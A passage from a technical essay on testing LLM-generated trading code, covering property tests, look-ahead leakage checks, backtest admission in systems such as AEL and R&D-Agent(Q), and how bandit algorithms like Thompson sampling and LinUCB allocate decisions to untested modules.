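A checker that must accept or reject arbitrary code will make mistakes, but its builder can choose whether it errs toward accepting bad modules or rejecting good ones. Rejecting everything the checker cannot show to be safe keeps out more bad modules but also some good ones. DrugClaw's filter would reject both of AEL's printed classes because they are classes, regardless of what they do. Some of the 17 HyperAgent versions that failed validation may also have been sound strategies with a forbidden import.

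Rejecting a good module usually does less harm than accepting a bad one. AEL would lose one model call and carry on with the modules it already has, whereas a bad module uses up episodes and, in a live account, money. A strict filter doesn't necessarily reject many programs. DrugClaw's rejected fewer than 1%, presumably because the model had been given the rules its code had to follow.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether one of their rules was too strict. Their interface does not let a program store text or Python's "no value" marker from one bar to the next, and many programs by weaker models broke this rule. When they relaxed it, the share of programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight coding model, that could run rose from 60.1% to 70.6%. But most of the newly runnable programs were silent failures, so the rule had mainly kept out code that was wrong for other reasons.

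Returning the error message to the model further reduces the harm of a false rejection, because the model can often rewrite the same idea in a permitted form. The agent in *SpatialClaw* does this within the same step. Khoroshilov and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts with feedback after each failure, and the overall success rate rose from 48.2% to 81.8%. Feedback mostly repaired programs that crashed or never traded. The share of programs that traded but implemented the wrong strategy, according to the judge, rose from 2.7% to 5.6%.

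## Testing what the code does

Testing a module's behaviour requires a description of what it should do and some inputs to try it on. Each of AEL's printed classes begins with a one-line description that the model wrote, which is enough to test the code against. Reading the printed code line by line reveals the faults below, which Xu and colleagues do not discuss.

### The planner

The description of `MomentumReversalPlanner` is "Reduce position when momentum reverses intraday." The table shows the weight the class gives one share before normalisation. The last column shows the weight the share would get without the class's reversal rule.

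| Previous score | Latest score | Raw weight | Without the reversal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| missing | −0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The top two rows match because the code uses the score's absolute value, so a share in steady decline gets as much weight as one in a steady rise. A turn from 0.8 to −0.8 reduces the weight. But after a turn to −0.3, the reversal rule gives the share a larger weight than the ordinary rule would, 0.05 instead of 0.03.

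A comment in the code labels 0.05 a "minimal position", although the ordinary rule goes down to 0.02, so the model probably chose a number that looked small without comparing it with the other branch. Halving the ordinary weight would have matched the description at every score.

Even when the reduction works, it lasts only one hour. Suppose a share scores 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8 in three successive hours. Its raw weight falls from 0.08 to 0.05 in the second hour but returns to 0.08 in the third, because the product of two negative scores is positive and the class no longer detects a reversal. The planner therefore buys the share back while it is still falling.

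How much this matters depends on the function that normalises the weights, which the paper does not print. If the function divides each weight by the total, the portfolio is always fully invested in the ten shares. Ten shares with steady scores of 0.3 would each get 10%. If one share's score fell to −0.3, its weight would rise to 15.6%. If all ten scores fell to −0.3 at once, as they might in a market-wide fall, each share would get a raw weight of 0.05 and the portfolio would stay at 10% in each, with nothing in cash. If the function instead leaves any unallocated weight in cash, the same change in scores would raise the amount invested from 30% to 50%.

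The analysis also assumes that scores run from −1 to 1, which the paper does not confirm. If scores ran from −10 to 10, the reversal rule would increase the position over only a twentieth of the range. If they ran from 0 to 1, the product could never be negative, so the rule would never apply. A builder should specify the range in the interface so that the model can use it when writing the code and the harness can test it.

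The last row of the table is the missing-data case. Xu and colleagues do not list the fields that the harness passes to a planner, so `prev_momentum` may not exist. If it doesn't, this planner never responded to a reversal.

### The retrieval policy

`RegimeFilteredRetrieval` has the description "Filter memories by current regime before scoring." Suppose the market has just started to fall, and the store holds 60 memories from a rising (bull) market, two from a falling (bear) market and one general rule. Sixty is realistic because three of AEL's seven training weeks were bull weeks with about 20 bars each.

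The filter keeps three items: the two bear memories and the rule. The policy should return five, so the class discards the filtered list and falls back to ranking all 63. AEL's relevance score multiplies four quantities: how well the memory matches the share, sector and tools; its quality; its recency; and a bonus for more distilled knowledge. The market regime is not one of them, so if the class ranks by this score, the regime has no effect once the fallback runs.

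The recency term is 0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.01Δ), where Δ is the memory's age in episodes. Suppose the bull memories come from the last 60 episodes, the bear memories are slightly older, and all match equally well and have the same quality. The four newest bull memories have recency terms between 0.97 and 0.99, and the bear memories about 0.68. The rule gets a bonus of 1.5, which puts it first unless it is quite old. The policy then returns the rule and four bull memories, and drops the only two memories of a falling market. (If the bear memories were the newest in the store, they would probably survive.)

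With two more bear memories, the filtered list would have five items, so the fallback would not run and the policy would return four bear memories instead of none. The policy would avoid this jump if it returned the matching memories first and filled only the empty places from the rest of the store.

The opposite problem could appear later in training, with general rules taking all five places. Every general rule passes the filter, whatever market it came from, and a typical run ends with seven to eleven rules, so the fallback never runs at that stage. At equal quality and match, a rule less than about 65 episodes old outranks even a brand-new record of a single episode.

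The filter also matches only identical labels. Xu and colleagues had to convert synonyms such as "elevated VIX" (high expected volatility) to "bear" before checking the model's regime labels against a fixed rule. If the store holds the original labels, the filter would treat "elevated VIX" and "bear" as different regimes.

None of this shows up in the reward. The bandit credits the policy for every episode in which it picks it, including those in which the fallback has switched the filter off. Xu and colleagues do not report how often that happened, though one line of logging would record it. Filtering may therefore explain little of the rise in mean reward after the policy entered the pool.

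### Examples and properties

The simplest behavioural test runs the code on an example with a known answer. A property test checks, on many random inputs, something that must hold for every input. Both kinds of test are short for these modules. The code below uses the condensed `weight` function from the discussion of syntax trees. In it, `bull`, `bear` and `rule` are sample memories, and the bear ones are older than the bull ones.

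```python
def test_weak_reversal():
    assert weight(-0.3, 0.3) < weight(0.3, 0.3)

def test_reversal_never_adds():
    for _ in range(1000):
        now, before = uniform(-1, 1), uniform(-1, 1)
        if now * before < 0:
            assert weight(now, before) <= weight(now, now)

def test_regime_filter():
    store = 60 * [bull] + 2 * [bear] + [rule]
    found = policy.retrieve({"current_regime": "bear"}, store)
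    assert found.count(bear) == 2
```

All three tests fail on AEL's code. An example test catches a fault only if its author chooses numbers that expose it. With scores of 0.8 and −0.8, the weak-reversal test would pass. The property test depends less on luck because about a quarter of random score pairs break the property, so even 20 pairs would miss the fault only about 0.3% of the time.

To write the property, the builder must also decide what "reduce" means. The example compares the weight after the reversal with the weight an hour earlier. The property compares it with the weight of a share that has the same latest score but did not reverse. When a score turns from 0.8 to −0.3, the code passes the example but fails the property.

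Every planner's weights, including cash, should add up to one and stay the same when the shares are listed in a different order. Other properties depend on the strategy. Most planners should give more weight to a share scoring 0.8 than to one scoring −0.8, but a planner that deliberately buys falling shares should not, so that test should be included in the request for the particular module.

### Comparison with the old module and replay

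Running the old and new modules on the same inputs shows what has changed but not which module is right. The request for new code indicates where the two should differ. AEL's model wrote the new planner because the existing one reacted too slowly to reversals, so the two should disagree after reversals and mostly agree otherwise. They would instead disagree nearly everywhere, because the new class reads only one of the twelve tools and ignores the rest, including those for risk and valuation. Comparing the planners on quiet days would immediately reveal that the new code replaced the whole decision, when the request was to fix one reaction.

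The same method works for retrieval. In the example with 63 memories, the new policy returns exactly what it would return with no filter. A harness can flag any new module that behaves just like something already in the pool.

Replay runs the new module on recorded episodes. Historical prices don't depend on what the agent holds, so the harness can calculate what a planner would have earned on any past bar, including bars where the bandit picked another planner. Replay should use episodes that played no part in the diagnosis, or the module may fit only the failure that prompted it. If a slow window is one trading day, the last four reflections before episode 120 cover about 16 bars, which leaves roughly 100 earlier bars for replay.

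A hundred hourly returns are far too few to rank planners by profit, and choosing the best of many candidates this way would overstate the winner's performance. Replay is more useful for counting events. A builder can see how often the reversal rule applied, whether positions fell when it did, and how often the retrieval policy used its fallback. If the reversal rule never applied in 100 bars, the previous scores are probably missing.

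Testing the code this way costs very little. The printed planner makes no model calls, so replaying it takes only arithmetic. A full replay of a retrieval policy needs a new model decision in each episode, but AEL's predictions cost about $2 for 208 episodes, or one cent each. Checking only which memories the policy returns costs nothing.

### Look-ahead leakage

Replaying past data in a backtest can give badly misleading results if the module uses information that nobody had at the time of the decision. This is called look-ahead leakage. The obvious case is code that reads tomorrow's price. Subtler cases include filling a gap in the data with the next known value, or subtracting an average taken over the whole period. Such code runs without errors and usually produces excellent results, so a harness that admits modules based on their backtests will favour it.

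AEL's interface gives some protection, because a planner receives the data for one bar and can't read later bars unless the harness passes them on. The risk is greater when generated code receives a whole table of prices. A simple property test catches most leaks in that setting:

```python
whole = factor(prices)
past = factor(prices[:t])
assert isclose(whole[t - 1], past[t - 1])
```

If the code uses only past data, deleting everything after a date cannot change its result for that date. The harness should try many dates, since a leak may affect only some of them.

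*AlphaSchema* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several guards against leakage. In this system, a language model writes factors, which are numbers calculated for each share each day to help predict which shares will do best. The system first chooses a plan with five parts: a market event, its context, up to three quality conditions, the expected direction of prices and the form of the output. The model then writes code for the plan at a fast and a slow time scale.

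The prompt limits each signal to information available by that signal's date. Before any backtest, the system checks that the code accepts and returns the right data, that its numbers are valid and that it uses no future information. Code that fails gets one repair attempt, and if it fails again, the plan gets a reward of zero. The simulated portfolio trades at the next day's opening price, so it cannot trade at a price that the signal has already used. Yi and colleagues also did not use data from 2023 to 2025 to select factors.

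They don't explain how the look-ahead screen works, which makes it hard to judge. A builder could use the deletion test above.

The reward contains a further guard. It is based on the rank information coefficient (rank IC), the correlation on each day between the ranking of shares by the factor and their ranking by later returns. The formula is

reward = 10 × rank IC + rank ICIR − 2 × lag loss,

where rank ICIR measures how steady the daily correlations are, and lag loss is the fall in rank IC when the signal arrives one day late. A factor that depends on tomorrow's price should lose most of its value when delayed, so the penalty applies to it. But the penalty is too small to deter leakage. Suppose a leaking factor has a rank IC of 0.5, ten times that of a good honest factor, and loses all of it when delayed. It gains 5 points from the first term and loses 1 from the last.

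The penalty is even weaker against larger leaks. The factors predict five-day returns, so a factor that copied the future return would still overlap with four of the five days after a one-day delay and would lose little predictive power. The penalty probably does more to discourage legitimate signals that fade quickly than to catch leaks, so the screen has to catch most of them.

### A factor that works but does not match its plan

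Yi and colleagues print one complete factor, and it seems free of look-ahead. It multiplies each share's price change by its change in trading volume and uses the sign of the product as the direction of the signal. The plan calls for "continuation", meaning that prices should keep moving in the same direction. But when a share falls on lower volume, both changes are negative and their product is positive, so the factor ranks the share as if it were rising. A share that rises on lower volume gets a negative signal.

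The factor still predicts returns reasonably well, with a rank IC of 0.047 in the test years, but a good backtest cannot show that code matches its description. Perhaps moves on low volume do tend to reverse. If so, the factor works for a reason that is not in its plan, and the plan would mislead anyone who relied on it to judge when the factor might stop working.

Yi and colleagues found the same thing in a separate, larger experiment. They took 100 strong plans and removed each of the five parts in turn, without telling the model that anything was missing. Of the 500 resulting tasks, 466 still produced code that passed every check, but the average size of the rank IC fell from 0.0185 to between 0.0131 and 0.0147, depending on the missing part.

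Models that pass such checks more often don't necessarily write better factors either. Given the same 100 complete plans, GPT-5.4 passed on the first attempt for 97 and Qwen3.6-Flash for 49. After repairs, the average size of the rank IC was 0.0116 for GPT-5.4's factors and 0.0161 for Qwen's.

### Admission by backtest in R&D-Agent(Q)

R&D-Agent(Q) requires a backtest before it admits code, whereas AEL admits code before measuring it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *R&D-Agent-Quant*. It writes factors and the statistical models that turn them into predicted returns. Each round starts with a hypothesis, such as that recent price rises tend to continue. The language model turns the hypothesis into tasks and writes the code.

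Co-STEER, the component that manages the coding, runs each program, returns any errors to the model and allows up to ten attempts per task. It also stores earlier successes and failures so that the model can use earlier fixes for similar errors. It puts simpler factors first, because their solutions may help with the harder ones.

A language model then reviews the code. If correct reference values exist, the model compares them with the program's output. New factors usually have none, so the prompt tells the model to accept code that runs without error and seems to fit the description. This is a weak standard. Li and colleagues tested Co-STEER, using GPT-4-Turbo, on 27 factors with known correct values. Its programs ran 89% of the time, but their output had an average correlation of only 0.65 with the correct values. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, programs ran 83% of the time and the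 average correlation was 0.34.

The prompts contain an example of a mismatch. In a sample trial record, a factor named `10_day_volatility` has a description about average trading volume but a formula for the variability of returns. The record marks the trial as a success, so the model receives the mismatch as a precedent for later rounds.

Before the backtest, the system removes near-duplicate factors. For each day, it calculates the correlation between a new factor and every factor in the library, then averages each pair's correlations over time. If the highest average is 0.99 or more, it drops the new factor. This threshold is very permissive; AlphaSchema excludes factors from its final pool at 0.7. The formula also ignores large negative correlations. A copy of an existing factor with its sign reversed has a correlation of −1 and would pass, though it adds no information. AlphaSchema avoids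 this by using the absolute value of the correlation.

The system adds the remaining factors to the existing library and backtests the combined set with the best prediction model so far. It backtests a new prediction model with the best factors so far. The language model then compares the results with the previous best and decides whether to replace it. In the sample decision in the prompt, the annual return rises from 7.7% to 9.7%, but the largest loss from a peak grows from 7.5% to 13.3%. The sample answer calls this a slight increase in risk and accepts the change. A fixed limit on losses would be easy to add and would block excessive losses that a language model might rationalize.

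R&D-Agent(Q) also uses a bandit, but unlike AEL's, it chooses only what to work on next. Its two arms are the factors and the prediction model. Its inputs are eight measures of current performance, and it learns from the improvement that follows. Since it never chooses which code makes a trading decision, an untested factor can waste a round of research but cannot affect the portfolio.

The main test covered 300 large Chinese companies from 2017 to August 2020. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the system earned 14.2% a year after trading costs, and its largest loss was 7.4%. The best conventional prediction model earned 9.8% a year, and the best established factor library earned 5.7%. The model calls cost less than $10. In 12 hours the system completed 44 rounds. Programs ran properly and gave valid results in 24 of them, but only eight of those 24 improved on the previous best in the backtest.

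When Li and colleagues replaced the bandit with random choice, the return fell to 9.0%. The bandit completed more rounds in the same time, but it did not find improvements at a higher rate. It found eight in 24 valid rounds, while random choice found seven in 19.

Backtests are a much better filter than parsing, but the ones in this paper have gaps. Li and colleagues do not make clear which years the admission backtests covered, and if they included the test years, the headline return is too high. They mention a check for leakage, but the section they cite for it describes only the removal of duplicates. They also say in one passage that trades take place at the next day's opening and in another that they take place at the closing price. A builder should set such details in code that the model cannot change.

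None of these tests can detect another kind of leakage. A language model trained after 2020 may already know which factors worked between 2017 and 2020. Li and colleagues reply that the model never sees prices or the dates of the test, but it doesn't need them to remember that a factor was successful. Their second test is more convincing because it ran from January 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. With GPT-4o, the system earned 13.6% a year on 500 smaller Chinese companies and 23.3% on the NASDAQ 100, well above the conventional methods in both markets.

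Yi and colleagues later ran R&D-Agent(Q) on the 300 large companies for 2023 to 2025. It beat the market index by 6.8% a year, while AlphaSchema, using the same kind of price data, beat it by 8.5%. But R&D-Agent(Q) had steadier excess returns, and its largest loss was smaller. Its approach seems to work when other researchers run it, though with less dramatic results.

### Code that passes its tests and still fails review

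Software engineering offers better evidence on what tests miss, because experienced people can judge the code. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects, and automated tests check each fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass. METR, which evaluates AI systems, adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

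The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the fixes that passed the tests, depending on the model. The researchers also included human fixes known to be good, to see how strict the maintainers normally were.

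Some of these rejections don't matter for a trading module. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, but neither affects the bandit's choice. But The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem. These errors are the equivalent of AEL's reversal rule. And people who understood the problem wrote the SWE-bench tests, so the tests were far more demanding than a syntax-tree check and a smoke test.

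The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones are much better. The tested agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

Some newer benchmarks directly measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's change. One is FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, which uses criteria written by maintainers. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax (*FrontierCode*, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest tasks in June 2026, with 13.4% of its changes meeting the criteria. A short class with a fixed interface is much easier to write, so the acceptance rate would probably be higher.

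### Who should write the tests

A person should write the properties that apply to every module of a given kind. AEL's model writes only two kinds, each with a fixed interface, so a dozen properties for planners and a few for retrieval policies would cover every class it adds. The person writes them once and doesn't have to read each new class.

Each request also needs a test for the fault the new module should fix. A language model can draft this test from the diagnosis, as long as it does so before the code is written. Otherwise the test may only record what the code does. A model that had seen AEL's planner could easily write a test requiring a weight of 0.05 after a reversal, and the planner would pass. The draft should come from a separate call, ideally to a different model, since two calls to the same model may contain the same misunderstanding.

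The harness can check the test by running it on the old module. If the old module passes, either the test doesn't detect the fault that prompted the request, or the diagnosis was wrong. Either way, the agent should not go on to write new code. This check would have been useful in AEL, where a streak of bad luck could trigger a request for a new planner even if the old one had no fault.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from open-source projects often check for one particular change and reject other valid solutions. If a test for the retrieval policy required exactly three items, it would reject a version that returned both bear memories and the rule, then filled the two remaining places with sensible choices. The test above checks only for the two bear memories.

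The model that writes the module should know the properties, because they are part of the specification. It should not see the sample inputs or be able to edit the tests. Code that recognises a few fixed examples can pass the tests without solving the problem, and fresh random inputs make that much harder. When a module fails, the harness can return the property it broke and hold back some inputs for a final check.

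These tests need to be run even if a language model has read the code, because a language-model judge passed the silent failures that Wang and colleagues described. Reading only the draft test for each request is much easier for a person than reading the module. The test for AEL's planner, for example, would be a single line about what should happen when a price trend reverses.

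## How a bandit gives untested code its first decisions

AEL runs none of these behavioural tests before it admits a module. Its bandit, unlike R&D-Agent(Q)'s, chooses the code that acts, so a new module can be put to use as soon as it enters the pool. How soon the bandit chooses a new module, and how often it chooses that module if it is bad, depends on the bandit's formula and on how the formula treats a module with no record.

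### Thompson sampling

AEL chooses among its retrieval policies by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. For each policy, or arm, the bandit stores two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution. This distribution is a curve from 0 to 1 that shows which average rewards are plausible for the arm. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow.

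In each episode, the bandit draws one random value from each arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw. It then observes the reward r and updates only that arm:

α → α + r  
β → β + (1 − r)

A new arm starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, under which every average reward from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Suppose the bandit picks a new retrieval policy for an hour in which the agent's score is −0.2. AEL converts the score to a reward of 0.4, so the policy's distribution becomes Beta(1.4, 1.6) and its mean falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

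In the textbook rule for fractional rewards, given in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the bandit tosses a coin that lands heads with probability r, then counts heads as a full success and tails as a full failure. AEL's update has the same effect on average and adds less noise.

### The chance of making the next decision

The new arm's draw comes from Beta(1,1), so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the highest draw among the old arms is m, the new arm's draw exceeds it with probability 1 − m. The new arm's chance of selection is therefore 1 minus the expected value of m.

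In AEL's worked example, the new retrieval policy arrived at episode 84, when the five original policies would have been used about 17 times each. With an average reward of 0.49, each original policy has a curve of about Beta(9.3, 9.7), whose standard deviation is 0.11. The highest of five draws, one from each curve, averages about 0.62, so the new policy has a 38% chance of making the next decision. It has a 91% chance of making at least one of the next five decisions, which span little more than a trading day at one per hourly bar.

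An agent is more likely to try untested code when it has a long record of its existing code, because the draws for the old arms then rarely land far above their averages. The chance is about 30% if each old arm has five uses and 45% if each has 100, and it approaches 51% as the number of uses grows.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the starting assumptions and the rewards so far. AEL therefore gives an untested class a 38% chance of being the best of six. That is far too optimistic, because the Beta(1,1) prior gives a new policy a 40% chance of averaging above 0.6, and none of the five original policies averaged more than 0.523.

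A builder can change this by choosing a different starting curve. With Beta(1,3), which has a mean of 0.25, a new module's chance of making the next decision falls from 38% to about 6%, so a good module would wait about 16 episodes for its first use. Russo and colleagues recommend basing the starting curve on past experience with similar options. A harness that has already admitted a few generated modules could use those modules' records.

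### The trace in AEL

Xu and colleagues report that the new policy's chance of selection rose from 0.18 to 0.34 between episodes 85 and 95. They also say that the policy started with an uninformative prior, which should have put its chance near 0.38 from the beginning. A chance of 0.18 would require the highest draw among the old policies to average 0.82, and none of those policies had an average close to that. The 0.18 may come from a different calculation, since it is close to the one-in-six chance that each of six equally uncertain policies would have.

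By episode 96, the new policy's curve had a mean of 0.55, higher than that of any of the original five. Given the reported chances of selection, the bandit would have picked it only about three times in those 11 episodes. Three uses with an average reward of 0.58 would produce that mean with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the new policy could easily have been worse than all the others.

### LinUCB

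AEL's Thompson sampling does not use information about the current situation, so if a policy works well in falling markets and badly in rising ones, the bandit learns only its overall average. For planners, AEL's fuller variant uses LinUCB, a contextual bandit, meaning it receives a list of numbers describing the situation before it chooses.

LinUCB comes from Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, who used it to choose articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context vector φ. For each arm, it computes

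φ·θ + c√(φ·A⁻¹φ), where θ = A⁻¹b,

and picks the arm with the highest result. The first term is the estimated reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if the arm has rarely acted in similar situations. The matrix A records the contexts in which the arm has acted, and the vector b records the rewards it earned in them. After a reward r, the bandit adds φφᵀ to A and rφ to b.

A new arm starts with the identity matrix for A and zeros for b. Suppose the context has two numbers, φ = (0.6, 0.8), and c is 1, as in AEL. The arm's estimate is 0 and its bonus is 1, for a total of 1. If it then earns a reward of 0.4, θ becomes (0.12, 0.16). In the same context, its estimate is then 0.2 and its bonus 0.71, for a total of 0.91. In the unrelated context (0.8, −0.6), its total is still 1, because the reward gave no information about how the arm performs there.

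An old arm with 17 uses in the first context and an average reward of 0.49 has a total of 0.70, so LinUCB would pick the new arm with certainty. If the new arm were no better than the old ones, LinUCB would still pick it about 17 times in a row, or for about 12% of AEL's 140 training episodes, before its total fell to theirs. The bonus also grows with the size of the numbers in φ, so a builder should scale them to a common range.

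The seven numbers in AEL's context include a company's sector, volatility, momentum and market value. Most of them describe one company, but the agent sets weights for ten companies in each episode, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how they combine the ten companies' values.

The paper's two accounts of the regime filter disagree on the bandit as well as on the run and the episode. In the trace, Thompson sampling picks the filter, but in the appendix that prints the code, LinUCB picks it when its "context features matched". The difference matters because only a contextual bandit, such as LinUCB, could learn to use a filter for falling markets mainly when markets fall. The method section and the pseudocode specify Thompson sampling for retrieval policies, so the appendix is probably wrong.

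Li, Chu and colleagues note that in the news setting, editors add articles to the pool and remove them, so a person has seen every new arm. At worst, a visitor shown a dull article doesn't click. AEL uses the same algorithm, but no editor reviews its new arms.

### UCB1 and epsilon-greedy

Two simpler rules, UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, treat new modules differently. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. In Russo and colleagues' version, the bonus is √(1.5 ln t/(α + β)), where t is the episode number. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the arm with the best average, but picks a random arm in a small share of episodes, often 10%.

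The table applies all four rules at episode 84, when five old modules have 17 uses each and average 0.49. The last column shows what happens to a new module that averages only 0.2. The LinUCB row assumes the context stays the same.

| Rule | Chance that the new module makes the next decision | If it averages 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 38% | 4% chance per decision after five uses |
| LinUCB | 100% | Three decisions in a row, then a long pause |
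| UCB1 | 100% | Eight decisions in a row, then a pause |
| Epsilon-greedy (10%) | 1.7% | About 1.7% per decision throughout |

The figures for epsilon-greedy assume that an untried arm starts with an average reward of zero. With 56 training episodes left, the new module would then have a 39% chance of never being tried. But if its first use earned a reward of 0.6, it would have the best average and would make more than 90% of the decisions until that average fell.

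Thompson sampling is a reasonable compromise between these extremes. It tries new code soon, without giving it a long uninterrupted run.

### What the bandit weeds out and what it keeps

A bandit is good at reducing the use of modules that usually perform badly. A retrieval policy that averages 0.2 over five uses has a Beta(2, 5) curve and about a 4% chance of making the next decision. But AEL's pseudocode has a step for adding policies and none for deleting them, so this policy would still make about two more decisions in the next 50 episodes.

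Rare disasters are a much bigger problem. Suppose a module earns a reward of 0.55 on 99 decisions out of 100 and zero on the remaining one. Its average is 0.5445, so the bandit will eventually choose it more often than modules that average 0.49. The reward cannot go below zero, so it does not reflect how large the rare loss was.

The size of the problem depends on how AEL turns hourly returns into scores. It cannot use the raw returns, because the average reward of 0.19 in the trace would then mean an average loss of 62% an hour. AEL must scale up the returns first, but Xu and colleagues do not give the factor.

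Suppose a return of 1% counts as a score of 1. The new module then gains 0.1% on a normal decision, while the old ones lose 0.02%. Any loss of 1% or more gets a reward of zero. If the rare loss is 20%, which is possible when most of the money is in one company, the new module loses an average of 0.1% per decision, five times as much as the old modules, but the bandit still ranks it higher.

The rare loss may not occur during training. If the module made all 56 decisions remaining after episode 84, it would have a 57% chance of never incurring the loss. A builder would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

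Outside the bandit, the harness could suspend any module after a single loss above a fixed amount of money, whatever the module's average. This would not prevent the first such loss, but it would prevent the module from repeating it.

### How much data a fair comparison needs

Telling a good module from an average one takes far more data than AEL has. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and one module has a true average of 0.49 and another 0.55. By the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, detecting this difference takes about 1,090 uses of each module. At four decisions a day, comparing the two would take more than two years of trading. AEL has 140 training episodes, or about 23 for each of six policies.

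AEL's rewards are fractions, which usually vary less than all-or-nothing rewards. If their standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.5, about 175 uses per module are enough. Xu and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, but even 175 uses are more than the whole training period allows.

A bandit can be useful without this much certainty, because choosing the better-looking arm more often can raise its average reward slightly. In AEL, however, the bandit would choose almost at random throughout training. If the five original policies shared the training episodes equally, each would end with 28 uses and a curve with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is larger than the 0.07 gap between the best and worst policies' average rewards.

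Theory doesn't guarantee that Thompson sampling will choose well here either. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* bounds its regret, the reward an agent loses by not always picking the best arm, by a constant times √(KT ln T), for K arms and T episodes. With five arms and 140 episodes, this is 59 before multiplying by the constant, which is unspecified. Always using AEL's worst original policy instead of its best would lose only about 10.

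Replay can avoid part of the shortage by filling in the rewards of the modules that the bandit did not pick. At about one cent per decision, running all six retrieval policies in every training episode would add about $7. Each policy would then have 140 rewards, and comparing the policies hour by hour would cancel out much of the market's movement. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Conservative Bandits* that learners with this fuller information lose almost no reward by staying close to a trusted default, while bandits lose a meaningful amount.

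### AEL's replay

To check whether Thompson sampling had chosen well, Xu and colleagues simulated other selection rules by drawing at random from the rewards that each of the five original policies had earned in training. They ran 50 simulations for each of the five training runs.

| Selection rule | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.490 |
| Simple rotation | 0.490 |
| UCB1 | 0.494 |
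| Epsilon-greedy (10%) | 0.516 |
| Always the compressed-memory policy | 0.523 |
| The best policy of each run, chosen in hindsight | 0.547 |

Thompson sampling did no better than taking turns, as the arithmetic above predicts. Epsilon-greedy did somewhat better, probably because it commits earlier. This fits Russo and colleagues' warning that Thompson sampling can do poorly when there is little time to benefit from exploration. Thompson sampling does much better over long periods. In their simulation of 20,000 recommendations from 1,000 items, it got about 72 fewer clicks than perfect choices would have, while UCB1 got 1,223 fewer.

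The hindsight figure overstates the potential gain, because the best of five noisy averages is partly due to luck. The winning policy was the window of recent episodes in three runs, a wide-ranging policy in one and compressed memory in one. All five runs used the same prices in the same order, so these differences came from randomness in the agent.

In reply, Xu and colleagues argue that the bandit matters mainly for trying new policies. They say a Beta(1,1) prior gives a new policy a fair chance, whereas UCB1 would always pick it and epsilon-greedy would pick it too rarely. The calculations for episode 84 support this description, but it is a good reason to use Thompson sampling only if new policies deserve early use. The replay cannot test whether they do because it includes only the original five policies.

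The reply is also wrong that every fixed policy earned less than the bandit in training. Two earned more, compressed memory (0.523) and the recent window (0.514). The reply's other argument is that adaptive selection scored better in the test period. To settle the question, Xu and colleagues would have to run the whole agent with each selection rule and let the model add policies in every version. They left this for later work because of the cost.

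Li, Chu and colleagues showed that replaying old records is a sound way to evaluate any bandit if the choices in those records were random and the situations were independent of one another. AEL's records, however, come from Thompson sampling in a market where one hour affects the next. Drawing the rewards in random order also removes any change over time, so the replay can't show which rule adapts best.

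### Changing conditions and a growing pool

Ordinary Thompson sampling gives a reward from the first week as much weight as one from yesterday. If the market changes, the bandit keeps choosing an arm with a long good record for some time. Russo and colleagues describe a simple way to let old evidence fade. Before each update, the bandit moves every arm's α and β a small fraction γ of the way back to their starting values. With γ = 0.01, a reward has 37% of its original weight after 100 episodes. In their simulations with drifting rewards, this version maintained its performance while ordinary Thompson sampling got steadily worse.

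Records of failure fade too, so a module that failed in the spring would be back in use by the autumn. A builder who lets evidence fade should therefore delete failed modules. Fading also works only if conditions last long enough for the bandit to identify a good arm. AEL's training data switches between rising, falling and flat weeks of about 20 episodes each, which allows only three or four uses of each policy per week.

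Xu and colleagues instead rely on the language model to add a suitable policy when conditions change. They illustrate this with a simulation of ten arms in which the best arm changes about every 50 episodes. In the last phase, Thompson sampling averaged 0.359 with the original ten arms and 0.452 when the program could add an eleventh, while UCB1 averaged 0.410 with the original ten. Over the whole simulation, Thompson sampling with the extra arm averaged 0.400, about the same as UCB1's 0.402 without it. The eleventh arm was certain to help because they had set it to succeed 70% of the time in that phase, whereas new code from a language model may not help.

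Each arm added to the pool takes episodes away from the others. *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and Jain, 2020) shows that when the pool keeps growing, the regret of standard bandit algorithms rises in proportion to time. No algorithm can avoid this if the best arm is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If good arms tend to come early, an algorithm can do better by exploring new arrivals only during the first part of the run.

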